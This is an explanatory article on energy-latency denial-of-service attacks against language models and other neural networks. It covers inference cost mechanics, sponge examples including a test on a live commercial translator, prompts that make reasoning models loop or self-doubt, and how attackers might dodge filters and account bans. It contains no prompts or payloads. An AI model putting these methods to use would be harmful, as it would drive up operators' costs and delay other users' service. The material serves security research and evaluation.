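# Energy-latency denial-of-service against interactive AI systems: why success is measured in energy and latency, not imperceptibility

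## How interactive AI systems spend time and energy

An energy-latency attack makes an AI system do far more computation for a request than the request would normally need. The answer may still be correct, but it comes late, the same machines serve fewer people, or the operator pays more to run them. The survey *Energy-Latency Attacks* (Brachemi Meftah, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to work by Shumailov and colleagues on sponge examples, which are inputs crafted to maximise the energy or time a model spends. Interactive systems such as chatbots and coding assistants are an obvious target because somebody is waiting for the reply. Judging whether an attack on one of them worked takes some knowledge of where the time and energy go, which is easiest to learn by following one chat request through the system.

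### From the prompt to the last token

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It receives a request as a string of tokens called the prompt, which contains the user's message, usually preceded by the earlier conversation and the operator's instructions. *A Systematic Characterization of LLM Inference on GPUs* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) describes two phases in processing a request. In the first, called prefill, the model processes all the prompt tokens in parallel and stores two sets of numbers for each, its keys and values. The model keeps these in the key-value cache so that it doesn't have to reprocess the whole text at every later step.

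In the second phase, called decode, the model generates the answer one token at a time. Each step takes the newest token, reads the cached keys and values of all earlier tokens, produces one more token and adds that token's entry to the cache. The steps must run in order because each needs the result of the last. Prefill keeps the chip's arithmetic units busy, while a decode step spends most of its time fetching the model's weights and the cache from memory to produce a single token.

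The length of an answer isn't fixed in advance. Generation normally ends when the model emits the end-of-sequence token, a special symbol that marks the end of the answer. If the model never emits it, generation stops at the output limit, the largest number of tokens the system will generate for one request. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Stop reasons and fallback* lists both endings and a third, which occurs when the prompt and answer together fill the model's context window. A reply that hits the output limit still counts as a successful response in Anthropic's system, so an operator who watches only for errors will not notice it.

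An attacker can exploit the gap between the length of a typical answer and the output limit, which can be large. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites a check of 1,455 public translation models, of which 1,370 allowed between 500 and 600 tokens of output, far more than a translation typically needs.

### Why long answers cost more

Wang and colleagues measured the two phases on a single Nvidia A100, a data-centre graphics processor (GPU). When they held the answer at 256 tokens and lengthened the prompt from 16 to 2,048 tokens, energy use stayed at about 440 joules, give or take 2%. When they lengthened the answer instead, energy use rose almost linearly, by about 1.72 joules per extra token.

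Vellaisamy, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads*, write the relation as a simple sum:

energy of a request = fixed energy + (number of output tokens × energy per step)

The fixed part of the energy use covers prefill and setting up generation. Longer answers spread it over more tokens, so energy per token can fall while the total rises, and someone tracking only joules per token would miss the increase. In one test, the researchers ran 16 requests together on a small model, each with a prompt of about 4,000 tokens, and raised the output from 10 tokens to 512. Energy per token fell from 7.46 joules to 0.72, while total energy rose fivefold, from 1.19 to 5.93 kilojoules.

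Energy use no longer rises linearly with answer length once answers become very long. On an 8-billion-parameter model, Vellaisamy and colleagues found that the average token took 0.55 joules in answers of 128 tokens and 2.36 joules in answers of 8,192. Sixty-four times as many tokens therefore took about 275 times the energy. The likely reason is that each new token enlarges the cache that every later step must read. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (Yang and Armour, 2026) reports the same pattern in runs of up to 128,000 tokens, where tokens near the end took 2.0 to 4.9 times as much energy as those near the beginning.

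Processing the prompt also takes time and energy. *The Real Cost of Context* (2026) argues that this stage, prefill, matters more as people give models longer documents, because the number of operations in prefill grows with the square of the prompt's length. The effect appears in latency at shorter prompt lengths than in energy. In one of Wang and colleagues' tests, with answers of 128 tokens, prefill became the larger part of the delay at prompts of around 2,000 tokens. For ordinary chat messages, though, an attacker would most want to control the length of the answer.

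### Reasoning tokens

Many current models generate reasoning tokens before they answer. These tokens are generated step by step, like the answer, and require the same kind of computation, but the user often never sees them. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning models*, a model may generate from a few hundred to tens of thousands of them for one problem. OpenAI hides the raw reasoning and bills it as output. Its output limit covers both the reasoning and the answer, so a request can reach the limit before producing any visible text, and the customer still pays.

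Yang and Armour measured the extra energy that reasoning uses by running 44 pairs of configurations on the same model weights and hardware, with reasoning switched off and on. Reasoning multiplied energy use by about 3.7 on average and raised the share of requests that hit the output limit from 3% to 17%. The test used ordinary benchmark questions with no attacker involved, so long or truncated replies are poor evidence of an attack by themselves.

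### How one request slows another

Serving requests one at a time wastes the hardware because each decode step reads the entire model from memory to produce one token. Operators therefore run many requests together in a batch, so that one reading of the weights serves them all. When Yang and Armour switched a server with eight H100 GPUs from full batches to one request at a time, throughput fell by a factor of 11 while power fell by a factor of only 1.5, and each token took on average 6.6 times as much energy.

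Early systems waited for every request in a batch to finish before admitting new ones, so a single long answer held up the rest. Most modern systems use continuous batching, which *GAUSS* (2026) describes as updating the batch after every token so that waiting requests can replace finished ones. This removes the worst kind of queue, except on small installations that handle one request at a time. There, as *Clairvoyant* (2026) points out, a short request that arrives behind a long one must wait for the long one to finish.

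Requests in the same batch still affect one another because they advance together. A request with a long history to read lengthens each step for the others. In *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026), adding one long-context request to the batch raised another request's time per token by 38.3%, and adding two raised it by 79.7%. Processing a long prompt can also interrupt generation for other requests, unless the system splits this processing, called prefill, into chunks.

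Requests also share memory. Each request has its own entries in the key-value cache and keeps them until it finishes. *Making Preemption Productive in Long-Output LLM Serving* (2026) gives the size per token, for models of the Llama and Qwen families, as 2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number. For Llama 3.1 8B in its usual 16-bit format, that is 2 × 32 × 8 × 128 × 2, or 131,072 bytes, so a sequence of 8,192 tokens takes up one gibibyte. A request's final length is unknown when it arrives. *Service-Induced Congestion in Memory-Constrained LLM Serving* (2026) explains that a request that fits on admission can cause an overflow later, because its cache keeps growing while the system serves it. The system then has to suspend some requests to make room, and when many outputs are long, existing systems can leave a large fraction of requests stalled for minutes.

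How much of this delay a user would notice depends heavily on the load. One test in *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) mixed 40 short requests with 8 long ones, with outputs of 800 tokens, under continuous batching. The short requests slowed by only 2 to 7% at the median and by at most 4% at p99, the response time that 99% of requests stay under. This is good evidence that a few moderately long answers do little harm on a well-run server. But on Llama 3.1 8B, one of the two models tested, the output of all eight long requests would take up less than a gibibyte of cache, so the test never came near the memory shortage that causes the severe stalls.

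### Energy is power multiplied by time

Power, measured in watts, is the rate at which a machine uses energy. The energy it uses, measured in joules, is its average power multiplied by duration. Niu, Sencer and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Token-Energy Law of LLM Decode* that a run at lower power can therefore use more energy if it lasts long enough.

Generating text can draw less power than processing the prompt (prefill) but use more energy, because it takes longer. Vellaisamy and colleagues recorded about 559 watts on one GPU for requests that were nearly all prefill, and about 273 watts for requests with 128 tokens of output. When they ran a larger batch with 512 tokens of output, everything after the first token accounted for 91% of the energy. A power meter would therefore show nothing alarming during an attack that prolongs answers, and might even show a drop.

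Energy is power multiplied by time, so energy and latency usually rise together, but one can rise much more than the other. A request waiting in a queue is delayed while using almost no energy of its own. A chip with idle capacity can process extra work in parallel, which adds more energy than latency. When Vellaisamy and colleagues processed four 512-token prompts at once instead of one, the time rose from about 25 milliseconds to under 29, an increase of at most 14%, while the energy rose by about 55%. Measuring either energy or latency is therefore an unreliable way to estimate the other, and an attack can succeed by one measure and fail by the other.

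All these energy figures cover only the GPUs. Yang and Armour cite Google's production measurements, in which host computers, idle capacity and building overhead brought the total to roughly 1.7 times the energy of the active accelerators.

### Attacks on the answer and attacks on the service

Computer security traditionally sorts harms into breaches of confidentiality, integrity and availability. An integrity attack on an AI system tries to make it give a wrong answer, such as misreading a road sign. An availability attack tries to delay the answer, increase the energy needed to produce it, or prevent it altogether. Gu and colleagues stress that an availability attack may leave the answer unchanged, often by design, so a monitor that checks only the quality of answers can miss it.

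The familiar attack on availability floods a system with so many requests that the network or the servers run out of capacity. Operators respond with rate limits, traffic filters and spare machines. An energy-latency attack can instead increase the work done for each request. A single well-formed message of ordinary size triggers far more internal work than usual, and it passes a rate limit because it is only one message. The amplification factor is the ratio of the time or energy that message uses to the amount comparable ordinary requests use.

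Software engineers knew of this kind of attack long before language models, and Gu and colleagues name two forms of it as the closest analogues. The first abuses regular expressions, the patterns that programs use to search text. Some matching engines try alternatives one after another, and a short string crafted for a poorly written pattern can force them through an exponential number of attempts. The second abuses hash tables, which are fast because they spread entries over many slots. If an attacker picks entries that all land in the same slot, every lookup has to search a long list. In both cases the input is small and valid, and the extra work comes from how the program handles it. The comparison is less exact for a language model, where the work depends on what the network has learned and nobody can find the slow path by reading the code. Ordinary hard questions also cause long computations,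 so Gu and colleagues compare an attacking input with harmless ones of the same size and settings before they call the extra work amplification.

### Adversarial examples and the limit on pixel change

Research on energy-latency attacks took many of its methods from earlier work on integrity. Szegedy and colleagues had shown that image classifiers are vulnerable to adversarial examples: inputs that somebody has altered on purpose so that the model errs. The attacker starts from a clean image *x*, adds a change δ, and searches for the δ that does most to push the model towards the error. Researchers usually wanted the altered picture to look the same as the original to a person, so they put a limit on δ:

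‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε

The bars stand for a norm, a measure of the total size of the change, and ε is the budget. The subscript *p* determines how the norm combines the changes to individual pixels. With *p* = 2, the norm is the ordinary straight-line distance between the two images. With *p* = ∞, only the largest change counts, so every pixel may change, but none by more than ε. A common budget for *p* = ∞ is 8/255. Digital images usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so this budget lets each value change by at most 8, or about 3% of the range.

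The limit approximates imperceptibility and can be wrong in both directions. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel may change many values by far more than 8 steps, yet nobody would notice. A faint pattern across a clear sky can stay within the limit and still be noticeable. Text has no equivalent scale, since a character either changes or it doesn't, so researchers tend to count edits.

Brachemi Meftah and colleagues explain that an attacker can often turn this method into an energy-latency attack just by making the search maximise the work done, such as the number of decode steps or activated layers, instead of the classifier's error. The limit on δ often stays the same. GateDrain, an attack that Gu and colleagues review, keeps δ within 8/255 while lowering the confidence of a small model on a device, so that the device passes more images to a larger model in the cloud. In the tested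 system, the share of images passed on rose from 46.3% to 99.9%, although the attacker sent no extra requests.

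## Why an attacker who wants to exhaust a service need not hide the input

The limit on pixel changes suits an attacker who wants an altered picture to pass for the original. Someone who types a request into a chatbot has no original to imitate, so the request can look as strange as they like, as long as the system accepts it and uses a lot of energy or time to process it.

Brachemi Meftah and colleagues make this point when they review how researchers measure energy-latency attacks. They write that such attacks may not prioritise imperceptible inputs if the target application is interactive or the attacker wants an immediate denial of service. Energy consumption and latency are then the primary measures of success. The survey goes on to describe situations in which appearance or behaviour still matters:

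- If somebody can inspect the input, it must closely resemble the clean original. The survey puts most attacks on already trained models in this group.
- Poisoned training data must also resemble clean data if the attacker controls only part of the training process, because others may inspect it.
- An attacker who controls the whole training process can use any data, but the finished model must still do its main task about as well as a clean one.
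- A backdoored model, which misbehaves only when a hidden trigger appears in the input, must match a clean model in accuracy and efficiency on ordinary inputs.

The first exception could cover almost every case, since somebody could in principle inspect almost any prompt. But the five attacks that the survey cites for it all target vision systems, and one of them, SlowFormer, adds a patch to the corner of the picture, so the result does not closely resemble the original. In a later comparison, Brachemi Meftah and colleagues distinguish cases by the attacker's goal instead. Attacks on vision systems typically raise energy use gradually over a long period, so the attacker needs to avoid filters. Stealth is not a major concern for an attacker who wants an immediate outage. This distinction is easier to apply because an evaluator can usually establish the attacker's goal more easily than who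 might have inspected the input.

### The argument in four steps

The reasoning behind the claim runs as follows:

1. Imperceptibility matters when a person compares the altered input with an original.
2. A user who writes the request supplies no original and faces no bystander.
3. Once the model has processed the request, the time and energy are gone, even if somebody notices afterwards.
4. A limit on the input's appearance therefore weakens the attack and gives the attacker nothing in return.

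Step 1 is close to a definition, but it leaves out people who become suspicious without ever having encountered the original. A burst of static from a smart speaker would puzzle anyone in the room, whatever recording it started from. Those listeners judge whether the sound seems normal, which is a looser test than whether it matches the original.

Step 2 holds when the attacker is also the user, but not when someone else submits the input, for instance by uploading a picture that the attacker has doctored. Many services also run software filters on incoming requests, but a filter has no original to compare the input with either.

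Step 3 applies only to work already done, so it assumes that nobody intervenes while the model is still generating. An operator who notices a problem during generation can cancel the request and save the remaining computation. Cancelling a 6,000-token answer after 1,000 tokens saves five-sixths of the decode steps, and a larger share of the decode energy because later tokens use more energy than earlier ones.

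Removing the need to hide the input can't make the attacker's best option worse, but only experiments can show how much better it becomes.

### Denial of service among five kinds of attack

Researchers questioned whether attacks need to be imperceptible before anyone asked this about energy attacks. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) looked for real attackers who would have to keep their changes undetectable. They sorted attacks by action space, the set of inputs the attacker is free to submit.

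| Action space | What the attacker may submit | Example from Gilmer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | A given input, with changes that no person can detect | No compelling example found |
| Content-preserving perturbation | A given input, with any changes that keep its content | A pirated boxing match, cropped to defeat copyright matching |
| Non-suspicious input | Anything that looks like a real input to a person | A disguise that must get past both guards and a face-recognition camera |
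| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries a required content or payload | Spam that must still deliver its advertisement |
| Unconstrained input | Anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

The first two start from an input given to the attacker. In the other three, the attacker can build the input from scratch, so there is no original to compare it with.

Gilmer and colleagues also reviewed the examples that other papers used to justify small changes, and found that the attacker usually had an easier option. Researchers often imagined someone subtly altering a stop sign to confuse a self-driving car. That takes skill and may not work on the deployed system, whereas anyone can knock the sign over.

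Gilmer and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if it made the system assign a wrong label, so their scheme excludes denial of service as a goal. Their action spaces still apply, because they describe what an attacker can submit, whatever the goal. A person who sends requests from their own account has unconstrained input, apart from the service's rules on format and length. If a moderator reads requests first, the attacker needs non-suspicious input. If the attack depends on a stranger choosing to pass a picture along, the picture has to keep its content or at least look like a real one. None of these cases requires an undetectable change. The search for examples that do require one dates from 2018 and cannot rule out that one exists, but a person attacking a chatbot through its own text box is very far from being such an example.

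### What the sponge examples paper measured

In *Sponge Examples*, Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues (2021) studied an attacker who does not need to hide the input. They observed that two inputs of the same size can require very different amounts of work, and they called the difference between the average and worst cases the energy gap. They kept the number of characters or pixels fixed, so any increase in work came from how the model handled the input.

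They considered three attackers, none of whom faces a rate limit:

- The white-box attacker knows the model's architecture and parameters.
- The interactive black-box attacker knows neither, but can send as many queries as they like and measure the time or energy each one takes.
- The blind attacker knows nothing about the target and can't measure it, so they have to reuse sponge examples that worked on another model.

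The researchers used a genetic algorithm to find sponge examples for text. It starts with random sentences, scores each by how much work it causes, recombines and mutates the highest scorers, and repeats. The white-box attacker calculates the score from the number of operations inside the model, while the black-box attacker uses measured time or energy. Because the score depends only on these quantities, the search does not favour text that resembles an ordinary sentence.

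The team tested language-understanding and translation models on an Nvidia GPU, an Intel processor and a simulator of a specialised chip. They compared sponge examples with natural text and with random characters of the same length. The table shows some of their white-box results on the GPU, as multiples of the natural-text figure.

| Task and input size | Energy, random text | Energy, sponge example | Time, sponge example |
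|---|---|---|---|
| Judging grammar, 50 | 1.9 | 2.1 | 1.3 |
| Resolving pronouns, 50 | 13.5 | 26.6 | 20.6 |
| English to French, 15 | 2.7 | 4.3 | 3.9 |
| English to German (2018 model), 15 | 1.4 | 30.8 | 26.5 |
| English to Russian, 15 | 2.8 | 26.4 | 22.9 |

An evaluator should expect the effect of sponge examples to depend heavily on the task. Of the 13 combinations of task and input size that the researchers tested, four showed more than a 25-fold increase in GPU energy, and six showed an increase of about 2.2-fold or less. The 30-fold increase in energy and latency that sponge examples "frequently" caused, according to the paper's summary, is at the upper end of the results. An older summary, still on the paper's listing page, gives a factor of 10 to 200, which the revised paper dropped.

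Shumailov and colleagues give three reasons for the large increases. Models split familiar words into few tokens and unfamiliar strings into many, so an attacker can raise the token count without adding characters. In one of their examples, a single typo in a rare 16-letter word raised its count from four tokens to seven. The search also found inputs that led to long outputs. Finally, every decode step also has to process the longer input, so the two effects multiply.

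The random text was obviously not a normal request, and no search was needed to produce it, yet processing it took 13.5 times as much energy as processing natural text in the pronoun task. The researchers compare this to barrage jamming, in which someone drowns out a radio signal by broadcasting noise. For some models, then, an attacker can do considerable damage with input that is obviously strange and takes no effort to make.

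The interactive black-box attacker also succeeded against an English-to-French model. Searches guided by either measured latency or measured energy raised both, although latency was the noisier guide because it varied with the state of the hardware.

Blind attacks were much weaker. Sponge examples created on one English-to-German model raised its GPU time 43-fold over natural text. When the researchers sent them unchanged to three other translation models, GPU time rose by a factor of between 1.6 and 3.3.

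Sponge attacks were far less effective on images. White-box sponge images raised the simulated chip's energy use by only 1 to 3% over natural photographs, and Shumailov and colleagues could not reliably observe the difference on a GPU. Most image classifiers scale every picture to the same size and perform nearly the same operations on it, so an attacker can do little to increase the computation.

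### The Azure translator test

The researchers then tried the interactive black-box attack on Microsoft's Azure translator, a live commercial service. They paid for access and sent well-formed requests of 50 characters, although Azure accepted up to 10,000. They used response time to guide the search. In all four runs, they found inputs that took far longer to translate than ordinary text. The slowest took about 6 seconds, or 6,000 times the average of 1 millisecond for natural text. Some of the 50-character inputs produced translations thousands of characters long.

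A web copy of the paper gives the increase in this test as "111ms to 666s" because the conversion to a web page printed numbers three times. The same copy turns 1.15 into "1.151.151.15". The revised PDF of May 2021 gives 1 millisecond to 6 seconds in both the abstract and the introduction, and the 2026 paper *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* also reports about 1 millisecond to several seconds. The error is easy to miss because both pairs of figures give a factor of 6,000.

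The 6-second latency is better evidence than the 6,000-fold increase, because the baseline of 1 millisecond is very short for a translation, let alone one that includes a trip across a network. In one translation test on the researchers' own GPU, natural text took about 56 milliseconds, and 6 seconds would be roughly 107 times that. Shumailov and colleagues suspected that Azure stored recent results, because inputs that had been slow became fast when the search reused them. Stored results might also explain the low baseline, though the researchers do not propose this. They had no access to Azure's energy readings, so their suggestion that energy also rose by a factor in the thousands is an extrapolation from their other experiments.

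The researchers deliberately kept the test small, sending one request at a time and running it at night, when the data centre could cool its servers more easily. The experiment therefore shows how slow a single answer became, but not whether other customers had to wait, which a denial of service would require. The researchers reported the problem to Microsoft and worked with the company to add sponge examples to a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems.

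### What the attacker gains by dropping the limit

A study of image models defines the attacker's problem both with and without a limit on appearance. Haque, Yadlapalli and colleagues (2022), in *EREBA*, tested adaptive neural networks, which save energy by skipping some of their layers when an input doesn't need them. The researchers measured how much energy a small Nvidia computer used on each image and trained a second model to predict the result. They then searched for images with a high predicted energy, in two settings. Writing *E* for the energy the network uses, the quantities they looked for are:

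bounded: the maximum of *E*(*x* + δ) − *E*(*x*), over all δ in *R*

unbounded: the maximum of *E*(*x′*), over all inputs *x′*

In the bounded setting, the attacker starts from an ordinary image *x* and may add only a change δ from the set *R*, which keeps the result a meaningful image. Haque and colleagues aimed for changes that a person could not perceive. In the unbounded setting, the attacker may submit anything, even pure noise. These inputs include every image allowed in the bounded setting, so the maximum energy is at least as high. This proves the logical half of step 4 but does not show how large the gain is, and a real search may miss the maximum.

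Brachemi Meftah and colleagues judge that relaxing the limit on pixel change makes the worst case easier to reach but badly compromises stealth. They also say that strict limits have made other attacks on vision systems less effective. The headline result of *EREBA*, a 2,000% increase in energy use over the original inputs, doesn't show how much relaxing the limit helps, because it doesn't separate results under strict and relaxed limits.

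Dropping the limit can also make an attack much less work to prepare. In *The Impact of Uniform Inputs on Activation Sparsity and Energy-Latency Attacks*, Müller and Quiring (2024) examined why some images make a classifier do more work. A function in the network called ReLU turns every negative value into zero, and some chips save energy by skipping the zeros. An image of nearly uniform colour contains few patterns for the network's filters to respond to, so their outputs cluster tightly around zero. The next stage, batch normalisation, shifts these outputs, more often up than down. Because they are so close together, even a slight upward shift can lift nearly all of them above zero, and ReLU then leaves few zeros for the chip to skip.

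With that insight, an attacker can make nearly uniform images directly instead of searching for sponge images. On a standard classifier, ResNet-18, the share of non-zero values after ReLU was 59% for ordinary photographs, 67% for sponge images found by search, and 71% for nearly uniform images. On three of the seven classifiers tested, the uniform images produced a higher share than both search methods, and on the other four they came within three percentage points of the better method. A search took between 23 and 136 minutes per image on average, while a uniform image took almost no time to produce.

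This comparison shows that an attacker who doesn't care how the picture looks can skip the search. It doesn't measure what an attacker loses by staying imperceptible, because the older sponge images weren't designed to look natural either. Müller and Quiring also counted non-zero values without measuring the energy used to process them.

Brachemi Meftah and colleagues supply that missing figure. They ran several attacks on the same classifiers and estimated the energy each used. One was the sparsity attack by Krithivasan and colleagues, which limits how much it changes the image and tries to preserve the correct label. The table shows how much average energy changed, relative to ordinary images, for this attack and for nearly uniform images.

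| Classifier and image set | Sparsity attack, limited change | Nearly uniform images |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | +0.2% | +2.2% |
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | +0.1% | +3.1% |
| MobileNet-V2, CIFAR-10 | +0.8% | −1.3% |

Ignoring appearance helped the attack on ResNet-18 but hurt it on MobileNet-V2, where the uniform images took less energy to process than ordinary ones. The two attacks differ in more than the limit, so the limit may not fully explain the different results. All the effects are tiny, and no operator would notice a 3% rise from a single user.

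The language results are more relevant to interactive systems. In those experiments, the search ignored the input's appearance and raised energy use as much as 30-fold. Shumailov and colleagues did not run the same search restricted to small edits of ordinary sentences, so their results show how strong an unrestricted attack can be, but not how much a restriction would have weakened it. Step 4 is therefore logically sound, but the size of the benefit remains poorly measured. The best-supported benefit is reduced effort, since random text and flat images need almost no preparation.

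### Avoiding filters and bans is a different problem

An attacker who wants to keep a service slow for a week must send many requests, and the operator can block them or close the account. One could object that this attacker does have to hide.

Attackers who want to exhaust a service may also want to evade detection, but imperceptible inputs wouldn't solve that problem. A change to an input is imperceptible if a person comparing the two versions can't notice it. To evade detection, an attack must not be flagged by a particular observer, such as a filter or a billing monitor, before some stated time. That observer may never examine the input and may instead track response times, the length of answers, or how often an account repeats requests.

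An attack can leave inputs looking normal and still be noticeable from its effects. GateDrain kept its pixel changes within the usual limit, but it made a device send nearly every image to the cloud, which anyone watching the traffic could see. Sponge poisoning, which corrupts a model during training, needs no altered input once the model is in use, but Brachemi Meftah and colleagues rate it poor on stealth because it raises the energy used for every input.

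Azure's translator assigned confidence scores above 0.9 to its translations of sponge examples, so a monitor that looked for low confidence would have passed them, however odd the text looked to a human reader. Müller and Quiring picked the photographs in a public collection that produced the most non-zero values. On ResNet-18 these photographs reached 68% non-zero values, slightly more than the sponge images found by search. Because the photographs are unaltered, they have no original to resemble and give a viewer no reason for suspicion.

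A perfectly uniform image would serve Müller and Quiring's purpose, but an operator could easily detect somebody sending the same image repeatedly. To avoid this, they add slight random variation so that each image differs from the last. The variation helps only against a system that keeps track of earlier requests, and it doesn't make the images look more natural to a person.

Email spam has worked this way for decades. A spammer must get past the filter and deliver the advertisement, but the message doesn't have to resemble any particular earlier email. Gilmer and colleagues describe spam as a repeated game, in which each side can respond to the other's last move. If a spammer keeps using one method, the defender can collect examples and train a filter on them, so a long campaign requires changing methods. They accept that some attackers would like their changes to be less noticeable, which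 can make an attack easier to deny or keep it useful for longer, but they found no attacker who needed this.

Detection can also hurt an attacker before the damaging requests begin. Shumailov and colleagues sent about 200,000 queries to Azure during their experiments. Brachemi Meftah and colleagues point out that most providers charge per request, so such a search costs money, and a provider that limits or bans unusual accounts could stop it early. An attacker can avoid the search by reusing sponge examples made on another model, but in the translation tests that cut the increase in GPU time from 43-fold to about threefold at best. Random text needs no search either, and in the same paper's translation tests it raised GPU energy to between 1.4 and 2.8 times the normal level. A watchful operator can therefore push an attacker towards weaker inputs, even though none of them has to look normal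 to a person.

When an attack aims to cause an immediate outage, an evaluator can ignore the input's appearance and record the extra time and energy used and the effect on the service. For a longer campaign, the evaluator also needs to record how many requests got through, or how much time passed, before a named observer stopped it. Pixel change and text similarity can't substitute for that measurement.

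## Measuring success in energy, latency and tokens

For a single request, an evaluator can record the energy it used, the time it took and the number of tokens the model generated. Energy matters most to whoever pays for the electricity or depends on the battery, and time to whoever is waiting for the answer. Tokens are the easiest of the three to measure. A researcher who rents access to a model can see how many tokens it generated but can't measure the server's energy use, so many studies of language models report token counts as a stand-in for energy and time.

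### Joules per request

Nvidia's data-centre GPUs keep a running total of the energy they use. An evaluator can read the total just before and after a request and subtract the first reading from the second, as Vellaisamy and colleagues did. They did not rely on the GPU's power readings because each is an average over one second, which is too coarse for a short request.

The counter measures energy for the entire GPU, which normally works on many requests at once. Vellaisamy and colleagues estimate the energy per request by dividing the batch's energy by the number of requests in it. This works in their tests because all the requests in a batch had the same length. In a mixed batch, it would assign the same energy to a 4,000-token answer as to a 50-token one, which would hide the attack. A safer method is to run the same workload twice for the same length of time, once with the attacking request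 and once with an ordinary request in its place, and take the difference in energy. This also cancels out the power the GPU draws when idle with a model loaded. Gu and colleagues likewise recommend counting only the extra resources an attack uses, not the service's normal usage.

Chung, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do the Joules Go?*, measured 46 models on two generations of Nvidia GPU, using the kind of software that real services run. One of the models, Qwen 3 32B, can answer with or without reasoning, which allowed them to compare two kinds of ordinary work on the same weights:

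| Qwen 3 32B on one B200 GPU | Chat, no reasoning | Problem solving, with reasoning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average output (tokens) | 627 | 7,035 | 11 |
| Largest batch (requests) | 512 | 128 | 0.25 |
| Energy per token at that batch size (joules) | 0.151 | 0.312 | 2.1 |
| Energy per response (joules) | 95 | 2,192 | 23 |

Generating 11 times as many tokens took 23 times the energy. Fewer long answers fit in memory at once, so batches are smaller and each token uses more energy. An evaluator who compared a maths problem with everyday chat would therefore find a 23-fold increase in energy, even though neither request was an attack.

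Energy figures also depend on the chip and the batch size, so a figure in joules means little unless the evaluator states both. Chung and colleagues found that batch size alone can change energy per token by a factor of three to five. When they compared the newer B200 GPU with the H100 at the same response speed, the B200 used a median of 35% less energy on language models, but the results ranged from 82% less to 53% more.

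Someone without access to the hardware can only estimate energy use. *From Tokens to Watt-hours* (2026) offers a formula based on a model's parameter count, which gives 0.374 joules per output token and 0.449 per input token for a model with 120 billion parameters. The formula is a poor guide to attacks because it assigns more energy to input tokens than to output tokens, contrary to the measurements by Wang and colleagues. It also gives the same result for any two models of equal size, but Chung and colleagues found that a 30-billion-parameter model that activates only a small part of its network for each token used less than a third as much energy per token as an ordinary 32-billion-parameter model.

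*Position* (2026), a paper on how to evaluate inference, recommends reporting joules per token alongside accuracy and latency. This is a sensible way to compare servers, but joules per token can fall even as an attack increases the energy a request uses. Niu and colleagues note that the figure also depends on which work falls within the measured period. To evaluate an attack, the evaluator needs the total energy used by the request.

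### Wall-clock latency

Wall-clock latency is the time from sending a request to receiving the last token of the answer. Evaluators often separately record the time to first token, which is the wait before the answer starts to appear. An attack that only lengthens the answer hardly changes the time to first token for that request, but an attack that adds hidden reasoning increases it, because the user sees nothing until the model has finished reasoning.

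Brachemi Meftah and colleagues warn that latency also includes delays outside the model, such as those from the network and the host server. These delays can hide much of an attack's effect. Suppose an attack raises the model's working time from 2 seconds to 20, a tenfold increase. If the network and the queue add 4 seconds to every request, the user's wait rises from 6 seconds to 24, only a fourfold increase. Delays that vary can also mislead. If the evaluator sends the ordinary requests at night and the attacking ones at a busy hour, the difference in traffic alone may look like a successful attack. Alternating the two kinds of request avoids this problem. An evaluator with access to the server can also time the model's work there, which excludes network delays.

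### What a token count leaves out

A token count doesn't depend on network traffic or on how busy the chip is. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *An Engorgio Prompt Makes Large Language Model Babble On*, used average output length as their main measure. They argued that the increase in length sets a lower bound on the increase in computation, because each new token takes a little more work than the one before.

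That argument leaves out the fixed energy each request uses. In tests by Vellaisamy and colleagues, generating 51 times as many tokens after a long prompt took only five times the energy, although energy grew faster than the token count in very long answers.

In *LoopLLM*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured energy and time on four models. Both rose almost linearly with the length of the answer and hardly at all with the length of the prompt. They only measured answers of up to 1,024 tokens, but some of their attacks produced more than 7,000, and a linear estimate probably understates the energy used at that length.

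The number of output tokens is an even less reliable guide to energy use when requests include images or video. Chung and colleagues found that requests with an image used 1.1 to 5.2 times as much energy per output token as text alone, and requests with video used 1.3 to 15 times as much. This is partly because the CPU has to prepare the images or video first, while the GPU works below capacity.

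*Chatter Attack* (Miao, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports both tokens and time. The attack adds text to a question so that a reasoning model begins by doubting itself and then keeps reconsidering. On a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 answering school maths problems, average output rose from 424 tokens to 13,346 (31.5-fold) and time rose from 4.7 seconds to 105.4 (about 22-fold). A second version of the attack, for attackers who can't see inside the model, produced 7,847 tokens in 91.7 seconds. The first version produced 70% more tokens than the second, but the margins of error for their times overlap.

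The 31.5-fold increase is also the largest of nine results. Miao and colleagues tested the original attack on three models with three sets of maths problems, and the median increase in tokens was 7.5-fold. On QwQ-32B, which already writes long answers, the attack raised tokens to 1.7 times the normal number and time to 1.2 times for one set of problems. An evaluator who knew only the 31.5-fold figure would greatly overestimate the danger to a service running that model.

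### From a measurement to a ratio

Researchers usually report the increase relative to an ordinary request. If the attacker has altered an existing input, the original is the natural comparison. Brachemi Meftah and colleagues give three such measures, all with the same form:

increase = (*M*(altered) − *M*(original)) ÷ *M*(original) × 100%

The measure is called I-Loop when *M* is the number of decoder calls, I-Latency when *M* is the latency and I-Energy when *M* is the energy. A decoder call is one step of generation, so I-Loop roughly tracks the growth in output tokens. All three are percentage increases, so 100% means that the quantity doubled and 900% means that it is ten times as large.

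The measures come from work by Chen, Liu and colleagues, who used them in NMTSloth, a 2022 attack on translation models. NMTSloth looks for a tiny change to a sentence, such as one altered character, that delays the end-of-sequence token until the model reaches its output limit. Gu and colleagues summarise the results of changing a single character or token in three public translation systems:

| Hardware | I-Latency | I-Energy |
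|---|---|---|
| Ordinary processor (CPU) | 85% to 3,153% | 86% to 3,052% |
| Graphics processor (GPU) | 76% to 1,953% | 68% to 1,532% |

At the top of the range, translating the altered sentence took about 33 times as long as translating the original on a CPU, and 21 times as long on a GPU. At the bottom, it took less than twice as long on either. The original is a fair baseline because the two sentences are nearly identical, so a difference in topic or length can't explain the slowdown.

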